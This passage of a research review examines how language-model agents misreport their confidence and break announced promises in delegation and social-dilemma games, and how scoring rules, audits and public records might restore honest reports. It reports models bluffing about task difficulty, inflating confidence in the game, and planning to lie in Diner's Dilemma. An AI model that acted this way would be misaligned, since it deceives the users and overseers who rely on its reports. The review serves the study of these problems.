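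Under-reporting means saying "low" about an easy task. The agent avoids a 15% risk of failing in front of the user but loses the fee, and Arghal and colleagues prove that this never benefits the agent when she delegates only after "high". It can benefit the agent only if she has come to read "low" as a sign of an easy task and "high" as a sign of a hard one. Strategic agents then say "low" about easy tasks, which she is willing to delegate, and "high" about some of the hard ones, which she is more likely to keep, so that she doesn't see the agents fail. Under-reporting therefore always comes together with over-reporting. Because honest agents still use the words normally, the meanings can reverse only if the user believes that fewer than half of agents are honest.

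### What a language model reported

Arghal and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download. They gave it the rules and payoffs, told it that it was a strategic and able agent, and stated its true chance of success on the current task, either 0.85 or 0.15, so it could not have exaggerated by misjudging its own ability. They created 100 situations by varying the user's beliefs about the agent and the weight of the second round, and asked for 20 reports on each kind of task in each situation. Before reporting, the model had to state what it expected to earn in both rounds from each possible report. It never played a second round or interacted with a user.

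The model reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones, and almost never under-reported. The false reports were lies in Sobel's sense, since the model had access to the true figure. But it was instructed to maximise its payoff and told that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. As with Smith and colleagues' meeting assistants, the result therefore measures how a model deceives when its instructions invite it to, not whether it would exaggerate unprompted. The rate of bluffing ranged from 56% to 86% across five versions of the prompt, and the main results come from the version with the lowest rate.

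The table shows how often the model bluffed on hard tasks when the user trusted it enough to delegate, next to the rate the theory predicts.

| Weight of second round relative to first | Trust survives a failure: model | Trust survives a failure: theory | One failure ends trust: model | One failure ends trust: theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 55% | 100% | 57% | 57% |
| 3 | 64% | 100% | 59% | 57% |
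| 1.2 | 58% | 100% | 53% | 57% |
| 0.54 | 75% | 100% | 69% | 100% |

The model bluffed more when the second round mattered less than the first, as one would expect of an agent weighing a fee against its reputation. But it also did so when its reputation was safe and the second round should have made no difference. Only one of the four weights made the second round matter less than the first, so the experiment can't show exactly at what weight the bluffing increases.

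The model's forecasts explain most of its remaining honesty. When the user was certain to delegate after "high", the model put the chance at 68% on average. When the next fee was guaranteed, it expected to get only 44% of it. When its stated figures favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. The model seems to have told the truth because it underestimated the user's trust, not because it was reluctant to lie, so a model with more accurate forecasts might well have bluffed more.

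### Judging its own accuracy

In a second experiment, the same model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chance of being right. Arghal and colleagues asked each question once plainly and once as the first round of the game, which gave 1,088 pairs.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
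| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Correct answers when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The model was overconfident before it had any reason to exaggerate, and the game doubled the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Nearly two-thirds of the increase came from worse answers rather than higher confidence. Arghal and colleagues could not establish why the answers got worse. The model's confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones only half as well as before, which is a clearer sign of strategic reporting. When the model had put its chances of being right below 60% outside the game, it claimed 60% or more in the game 65% of the time.

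### How much the user loses

Arghal and colleagues then estimated how much a user would lose because of the reports in the first experiment. They measured the loss as a share of the gains from delegation, meaning how much better off she would be with a truthful agent than with no agent. A user who takes every report at face value loses 68% of these gains. Knowing exactly how often the agent bluffs would help her only a little, because 71% of the loss comes from information that the reports no longer contain. Even if she knows that some of the tasks reported as "high" are hard, she can't tell which ones.

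These figures depend partly on assumptions. The experiment measured only the first round. For the second round, where about two-thirds of the loss occurs, the calculation assumes that strategic agents bluff on every hard task. It also assumes that less able agents report their confidence as the able agent did, although in a smaller test a model in the less able role bluffed 11 percentage points less often.

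### What a longer record would change

With more rounds, a user can make honesty worthwhile for the agent even though no single failure proves that it lied. Suppose she knows that the agent is strategic, half of its tasks are easy, and the game has no fixed end. She delegates whenever it reports "high", but stops for good after the first failure. A bluff on a hard task now earns the agent 0.10 but has an 85% chance of ending the relationship. With the payoffs above, reporting honestly is better for the agent if its discount factor is at least about 0.74. The user can reasonably refuse to delegate after a failure because the agent's reports are then uninformative. It would succeed at only half of its tasks, and she needs 60%.

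The theory in *The Confidence Game* leaves out this threat because it assumes the user's decisions depend only on what she believes about the agent. The threat requires her to dismiss an agent even when she believes it told the truth. Even an honest agent fails sometimes, so she would dismiss it after about 13 rounds on average. She and the agent would both prefer to start again, and Kivinen and Kuzmics found the same difficulty with such threats.

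She could instead collect more results and compare them with the agent's claims. If half of the tasks are easy and the agent bluffs on 56% of the hard ones, as the language model did, only about 60% of the tasks it calls easy will succeed, instead of 85%. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that the number of results needed to detect an exaggeration of size Δ grows in proportion to 1/Δ². She should therefore be able to detect a gap of 25 percentage points within a few dozen delegated tasks, while a gap of 5 points would take about 25 times as many.

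But an agent can be perfectly calibrated and still mislead. A forecaster is calibrated if, say, it rains on 60% of the days for which she forecasts a 60% chance of rain. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study an expert whose audience believes her as long as her past forecasts pass this test. Suppose the true chance of rain is always either 80% or 20%. She can pass by forecasting those figures, but she can also group some of the 80% days with some of the 20% days and forecast each group's average, such as 60% or 40%. Those forecasts are right on average but can conceal much of what she knows.

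An agent that can state any percentage could do the same to the user. It could report 60% for all of its easy tasks and for five in nine of the hard ones. Exactly 60% of these tasks would succeed, so no check of its record would find anything wrong. If half of its tasks are easy, it would get 78% of all tasks instead of the 50% it would get by reporting honestly. The user would be no better off than if she did everything herself. Jain and Perchet find that an expert who faces a calibration test can get the full benefit of a persuasion strategy without committing to it in advance. To get that benefit, Best and Quigley's adviser needed a coin that everybody could check afterwards. Limiting the agent to two reports with fixed meanings would prevent the trick, because tasks reported as "high" would have to succeed 85% of the time if "high" stands for 85%.

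### Testing the tasks she would have kept

The user in the theory maximises only her payoff in the current round, so she never delegates a task just to learn about the agent. Arghal and colleagues expect that a user who planned ahead would experiment, and that the agent would then gain less from hiding evidence. Such a user might occasionally delegate a task that the agent had called hard, which would lower her payoff by 0.45 on average if the report was true.

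Audits of this kind would expose an agent that under-reports, but they reveal little about one that only bluffs. Such an agent says "low" only about hard tasks, which honest and strategic agents fail equally often. As Arghal and colleagues prove, the user therefore learns nothing from the results about which kind of agent she has. A bluffing agent's lies are among its "high" reports, whose results she already sees. Since gpt-oss-120b under-reported on fewer than 2% of easy tasks, auditing it would have found very little.

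Outside evidence may be more useful for judging ability. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Endogenous Vindication*, study an expert who can block a project by withholding a certificate it needs, so her judgment is never tested. In some conditions she withholds it permanently, and clients never learn how good she is. Regular public reports on her other work eventually reveal her ability, but if they are rare, clients still lose much of what her advice could have earned them. The model doesn't cover lying, because her certificates can't be forged.

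### Paying for accuracy

Another remedy is to change how the agent is rewarded. A scoring rule rewards or penalises a stated probability once the result is known, and it is proper if a forecaster can expect the best score by stating what she believes. The Brier score, a common example, sets the penalty to the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that says 85% receives a penalty of 0.0225 if it succeeds and 0.7225 if it fails.

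Researchers already train language models this way. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for correct answers with a proper score for stated confidence. According to *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), the method's developers proved that, for a certain class of proper scores, this combination favours answers that are both accurate and calibrated. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies two recent confidence rewards that lack this property. Even a model trained to estimate its chance of being correct may misstate that chance if it is also rewarded for being chosen.

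Suppose the user deducts one-fifth of the Brier penalty from the agent's payment for each delegated task. In a single round, bluffing on a hard task would earn the 0.10 fee but lead to an average deduction of 0.12, so the agent would tell the truth. On an easy task, it would keep about 0.07 of the fee. If she deducted the whole penalty, the agent would expect to lose 0.13 on an easy task, more than the fee, so it would say "low" to avoid being scored. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that an ordinary proper scoring rule does not guarantee truthful reports when only the chosen action produces a result. Lovén and Tarkoma cite a proof that truthful scoring then requires the decision-maker to take every possible decision with some probability. Occasional audits of refused tasks are therefore useful for scoring the agent, although they did little to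 catch bluffing.

Even if every report is scored, an agent that can state any percentage will exaggerate to win approval. In Lovén and Tarkoma's example, an overseer wants to approve every action with at least a 40% chance of success, and the agent would accept an extra Brier penalty of up to 0.09 to get approval. An agent whose true chance is 40% would be willing to claim up to 70%, because that exaggeration adds (0.7 − 0.4)², or 0.09, to its expected penalty. If the overseer sets the bar at 40%, agents with a chance as low as 10% will claim 40% and pass. If she sets it at 70%, agents with a chance above 40% will claim at least 70% and pass, while the rest will tell the truth.

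The overseer then approves the right actions, although many of the reports are false. Anyone else who relied on the figure of 70% would be misled. The overseer also has to know how much the agent values approval compared with accuracy, which may be hard to tell for a trained model. Lovén and Tarkoma model a single exchange and leave open how far the threat of withdrawing approval later would restore honest reports.

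Removing the agent's stake in the decision is more direct. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) designs scoring rules that compensate experts for their interest in the decision-maker's choice. In the delegation game, the user could pay the agent 0.10 whether or not she delegates, plus a tiny bonus for each delegated success and an equal deduction for each failure. The agent would then gain from delegation only on easy tasks, so it would report honestly. When half of the tasks are easy, the user would gain about 0.075 a task compared with having no agent. That is less than the 0.125 she would gain from agents that were honest without this payment, but six times what she gained in the example where strategic agents always bluffed. The arrangement would fail if the agent's developer valued each delegated task for some other reason, such as keeping the user engaged.

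## Language models that announce a move and then choose another

Arghal and colleagues invited their model to bluff, but two other experiments from 2026 did not suggest bluffing in their prompts. The models received the rules of a game and an instruction to maximise their payout. They announced a move and then chose one, and as with agreements in Diplomacy, nothing bound them to what they had announced.

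### Promises that the researchers wrote

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-round games. In the Diner's Dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally, and each diner orders either a cheap or an expensive dish. In Public Goods, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. In the prompt, the researchers told the model which move it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, and asked what it would actually do. They wrote all the announcements themselves so that every model faced the same situations.

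On average, the models announced one move and then chose another in 56.6% of situations. Qwen3-30B did so least often, at 29.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash most often, at 68.2%. The average was almost the same for groups of three, four and five players.

These rates are hard to interpret as a measure of dishonesty. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5 broke exactly half of its promises at every group size. A model that always ordered the expensive dish would do the same, because half of the assigned announcements were for the cheap one. In Public Goods, GPT-5 broke about 83% of its promises. A model that always kept all its tokens would have the same rate, because five of the six possible announcements were to contribute at least one. GPT-5's choices probably didn't depend on the announcements it was assigned. None of the models lied in Sobel's sense, because none wrote its own announcement.

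The study is more informative about who gained from broken promises. Breaking a promise can help everybody. In one game, three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. If one announces a catch of two, the others announce four each, and all three keep their promises, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. The first fisherman can prevent this by catching only one fish.

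Models broke their promises in 72.9% of situations where they could gain by doing so without harming the group, and in 38.4% of situations where they could gain only at the group's expense. They also broke promises in 27.7% of situations where doing so would help the group but bring them no gain. All these figures assume that the other players kept their word.

### Ten rounds with the same partners

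In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then let models write their own announcements and play the same six games for ten rounds. Each group had five agents running on GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick or Claude Opus 4.6. In each round, each agent first privately wrote down its intended move and what it would tell the others. The agents then made their announcements one after another, so later speakers had read the earlier ones. Finally, each agent privately chose its actual move.

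After the round, everyone saw all the announcements, moves and payoffs. Each agent rated every other agent's trustworthiness from 1 ("will definitely defect/lie") to 5, with a sentence or two of explanation, and these notes appeared in its next planning prompt. The agents could therefore find out who had misled them and remember it, unlike listeners that are fixed by training and keep no record.

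However, the prompts did not state how many rounds there would be, or even that another would follow, so an agent may have treated every round as the last.

The table shows the share of announcements that agents broke in groups of five copies of the same model. Each figure covers 20 groups.

| Game | Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Claude | 100% | 6% | 22% | 21% |
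| Diner's Dilemma | GPT | 90% | 97% | 100% | 92% |
| Diner's Dilemma | Llama | 96% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Public Goods | Claude | 100% | 17% | 6% | 8% |
| Public Goods | GPT | 97% | 62% | 11% | 5% |
| Public Goods | Llama | 89% | 87% | 87% | 90% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Claude | 60% | 68% | 63% | 58% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | GPT | 10% | 19% | 36% | 33% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Llama | 98% | 41% | 59% | 70% |
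| Weakest Link | Claude | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weakest Link | GPT | 57% | 19% | 15% | 11% |
| Weakest Link | Llama | 72% | 52% | 12% | 10% |

No model was honest or dishonest in every game. Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma and only 6% in the second, while GPT broke at least 90% in every round. Agents were most honest in Weakest Link, where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward and extra effort is wasted. An agent gains nothing there by promising more effort than it intends to make, so the result fits the theory that messages become more informative as interests converge.

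In the Volunteer's Dilemma, by contrast, GPT agents broke more of their announcements over time, from 10% in the first round to 38% in the sixth. In this game everyone loses 5 unless somebody volunteers. If somebody does, the volunteers get 0 and everybody else gets 1. Shi and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to leave the volunteering to others. If so, they did it too often. Backing out has a higher expected payoff than volunteering only if the chance that somebody else will volunteer is above five in six. The agents' average payoff fell from −0.12 in the first round to −1.53 in the last, and they would have got 0 if all of them had volunteered every time.

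Repetition may not have caused any of these changes. The researchers did not run the same groups without the trust notes, or with new partners each round. They concede that the shifts towards honesty could come from habits triggered by the prompts' wording rather than from strategic learning.

### Honest agents that were no better off

In the Diner's Dilemma, the expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who eats it and adds 8 to the bill. The cheap dish is worth 5 and adds 2. With five diners, an agent's payoff depends on the others' orders as follows.

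| What the other four order | Agent orders cheap | Agent orders expensive |
|---|---|---|
| All cheap | 3.00 | 6.80 |
| All expensive | −1.80 | 2.00 |

An agent gains 3.80 by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order, and lowers each of the others' payoffs by 1.20. If all five order it, each gets 2, compared with 3 if all five order the cheap one. In a game with no fixed end, the agents could protect the better outcome by threatening to order the expensive dish forever once anyone does. An agent that ordered it first would gain 3.80 once and lose 1 in every later round, so the threat works if the discount factor δ is at least about 0.79.

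The Claude agents did not end up cooperating. In the first round, they all announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2. From the second round on, they mostly announced the expensive dish, ordered it and again earned 2. Their average rating of one another rose from 1.00 to 2.92, but only because they described their selfish choices more accurately.

By then, neither lying nor honesty earned an agent anything extra, because no announcement was persuading anyone to order the cheap dish. The GPT agents kept announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, and they also earned exactly 2 in every round. Based on payoffs alone, Claude had no reason to stop lying and GPT had no reason to continue. The senders in Wilson and Vespa's experiment were in a similar position once nobody believed them.

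Groups that combined Claude and GPT also earned about 2 each. According to Shi and colleagues, both models broke about 90% of their announcements in the first round and none by the fourth, while trust rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0. This pattern can be true of only some of these groups. When one GPT agent joined four Claudes, the reported deception rates over all ten rounds were 21% for GPT and 10% for Claude, which is consistent with it. When one Claude joined four GPT agents, the rates were 44% for Claude and 66% for GPT, which is too high for agents that stopped lying after three rounds.

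The Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements without harming anyone. They announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so they earned 2.99 on average, close to the highest average the group could earn. Their announcements were predictably wrong, like those of the adviser who always names the blocked road. Shi and colleagues don't explain why Llama did this. The Llama agents gave one another an average rating of 1.07, less than half of what the Claude agents gave one another, even though the Claude agents earned a third less. Anyone who chose a group by its honesty or its trust scores would have picked one that earned less.

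In Public Goods, greater honesty sometimes accompanied cooperation. A group's average payoff in that game is 5 points plus half a point for each token the average member contributes. GPT's payoff in the last round was 5.03, so its agents had come to announce truthfully that they would contribute almost nothing. Claude's payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which implies that its agents went from contributing nothing to contributing about two tokens each, and their average trust rating rose from 1.00 to 4.19. Claude's results are the study's best evidence that a repeated game can make announcements both true and useful.

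### What a private plan can show about intent

Cicero's developers said that when it broke its word, its plan had changed. The agents' private plans make this defence easier to check. If an agent plans to order the expensive dish and then announces the cheap one, a later change of plan can't explain the false announcement. Such announcements are lies in Sobel's sense, and Shi and colleagues found that they made up more than 90% of the broken announcements in the games where agents broke them most.

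GPT's broken announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma look more like changes of plan. Only 4.5% of them contradicted its plan at the time. In nearly all the other cases, GPT planned and announced the same move, then switched after reading everyone's announcements.

The procedure may have made the lies look more deliberate. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say in public, which suggests that the two might differ. The agent then saw its plan again when it wrote its announcement and when it chose its move, so a model that had written "announce cheap, order expensive" could simply follow that plan. Hiding the plan at the later steps would have shown how much seeing it again affected the agent's behavior.

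Broken promises look much less deliberate in the one-shot study. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning that accompanied 20,428 of them. In about half, the reasoning did not mention the announcement. The share ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini. The researchers concluded that the main problem was unreflective pursuit of payoffs, not deliberate deception. The prompts probably explain part of the contrast between the studies, since models were prompted for "brief reasoning" about a move in one and for a plan that covered both a move and a message in the other.

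A model's text may also fail to explain its move. In one case from the one-shot study, Qwen3-30B argued that it should catch no fish, because catching any would break its promise and might destroy the lake, but its recorded move was to catch five.

Even if a model's stated plan is accurate, it doesn't show that the model wanted to mislead anyone. By Shi and colleagues' definition, 98.2% of the Llama agents' announcements in the Diner's Dilemma were premeditated deception, but it is hard to see whom they were meant to fool or what Llama could have gained. The researchers describe the plans as self-reports that may not reflect how the model reached its choice. They also warn against using their rates as estimates for systems in ordinary use.

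### One Llama agent among four GPT agents

Llama tended to order the cheap dish, which worked well when it played with copies of itself but not when it played with other models. When one Llama agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four GPT agents and announced first, it earned an average of 0.82 a round, while each GPT agent earned 2.37. The gap was present from the first round and remained in the tenth. When Llama announced last, after reading all the others' promises, it earned only 0.23, while each GPT agent earned 2.68.

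In the first of these arrangements, the agents' average payoffs added up to about 10.3. The group's total is 10 when all five dishes are expensive, and each cheap dish ordered instead adds 1. These averages are possible only if the GPT agents ordered the expensive dish practically every time and the Llama agent ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds.

Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to Llama treating announcements as commitments and GPT treating them as cheap talk. The orders support this for the GPT groups. The GPT agents falsely announced the cheap dish about 79% of the time and truthfully announced the expensive one about 21% of the time. Llama's orders matched the GPT agents' announcements 52% of the time. Because Llama ordered the cheap dish in only 31% of rounds, 52% is the highest match possible, and it requires Llama to have ordered the cheap dish only when GPT announced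 it.

Yet the Llama agent's trust ratings of its partners were close to the bottom of the scale, averaging 1.2 in the first five rounds and 1.8 in the last five. These ratings may have had little effect on its choice of dish because they appeared only in the planning prompt. The prompt for choosing a dish included Llama's plan and four new messages from the others, but not its notes on how often they had lied.

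Whatever the reason, Llama kept responding to the false announcements, so they stayed profitable. Each time it ordered the cheap dish, it got −1.80 instead of 2.00, and every GPT agent gained 1.20. Jaques and colleagues' argument requires a liar's messages to lose their effect. Llama detected the lies, retained them in memory and could identify who had told them, but it kept acting as if the next announcement might be true. The GPT agents therefore lost nothing by lying, much as if they faced a listener whose training had ended.

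Even a fully sceptical Llama agent couldn't have given the GPT agents a reason to be honest. The most it could do was order the expensive dish every time, which would have left every agent with 2. The GPT agents would have lost their extra 0.37 a round, but they would have earned the same 2 by telling the truth about their orders.

Belief explains much less of what happened when a Llama agent joined four Claudes. Llama did even worse, earning 0.02 a round compared with their 2.62, although the Claudes had a deception rate of only 14%. The payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap dish in about half of the rounds. In more than a third of all rounds, it must have ordered the cheap dish even though a typical Claude had truthfully announced the expensive one. Llama seems to have kept the habit that had worked well among its own copies, and honest partners profited from that habit as easily as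 dishonest ones.

In groups of two Llama and three GPT agents, the Llama agents reportedly earned 4.38 each and the GPT agents only 1.53, which would mean that Llama was now exploiting GPT. This puzzling result could be a real effect of having an ally, or it could be a labelling error, because in some of the other games the deception rates for groups split two and three look swapped between the two models.

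One model can earn much more than others without exploiting them. In the El Farol Bar game, an agent earns 10 by going to a bar if fewer than half of the group go, loses 5 if the bar is crowded, and gets 0 for staying at home. Llama agents nearly always announced that they would go and then stayed at home. A Claude agent that joined four of them and announced last earned 8.55 a round while they earned 0.04. It used room at the bar that they had left empty, so its success didn't reduce their payoffs.

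### Changing partners and public records

Partners stayed together for all ten rounds in these games, which should have made honesty easier to sustain. In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde and colleagues compared mechanisms that might keep language models cooperating. Shi and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the cooperation produced by repetition deteriorates when an agent's partners vary, as theory predicts. But *CoopEval* measured cooperation, not whether agents kept their word, and the Diner's Dilemma shows that the two can differ widely.

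If partners change, a record of an agent's past conduct can follow it to new partners. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, tested such records in a simulated world of 20 GPT-5-mini agents. The agents built up industry and armies, which used up a shared natural resource, and everyone lost if it ran out. Each agent could attack one neighbour per turn, and in most versions it could announce beforehand whom it would attack, if anyone. In some versions, agents also saw a summary of how often each neighbour's announcements had matched its actions.

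The agents' announcements were false 44% of the time when the prompt didn't mention lying, and 65% of the time when it permitted lying. Showing the agents their neighbours' records left these rates about the same. It reduced "backstabs", in which an agent promises peace and then attacks, but these made up only about 0.4% to 2% of announcements to begin with. After most false announcements, the agent either didn't carry out a threat or attacked a different neighbour from the one it had named.

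The records had a larger effect on survival. The shared resource ran out in 13% of simulations without records and in none with them. When the prompt didn't permit lying, the agents preserved 54% of the resource with records and 40% without them. The agents attacked one another about as often with records as without them. Bhandary and colleagues cannot tell whether the records deterred the most harmful lies or helped listeners respond better to lies of every kind.

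The definition of a lie is also broad. Each agent announced its attack a turn in advance, and its neighbours might have become stronger or weaker before it acted. Without a record of the agent's private plans, an empty threat can't be distinguished from a sensible change of mind. A false threat may also harm the listener less than a false promise of peace, so the overall rate of lying was probably the wrong measure.

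### Messages that steady repeated play

An agent's record is of little use if its behaviour changes at random from round to round. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) found that messages can make the behaviour of four small open models steadier. Pairs of agents played one of four simple games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, for ten rounds. In half of the pairs, each agent sent the other a one-sentence message before every move.

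Agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Much of the difference came from two models, Qwen and Granite, which usually switched back and forth every round without messages, even in a game where one move was always better. Messages also raised average payoffs, because the agents mostly settled on the move that was better for both when both chose it. But messages made play less steady in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting.

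Part of the effect may have little to do with communication. In a follow-up, Lorè and colleagues replaced the partner's message with unrelated text and calculated the models' expected rate of switching. For Qwen, the real message reduced this rate by 12.9 percentage points and the unrelated text reduced it by 7.4. For Falcon, another of the four models, the unrelated text reduced it about as much as the real message did.

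The experiment did not measure whether the messages were true. Steadier play makes it easier for a partner to learn what an agent will do and notice when its actions differ from its messages, but it doesn't make the messages more reliable. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive dish in every round but announced the cheap one in nearly all of them.
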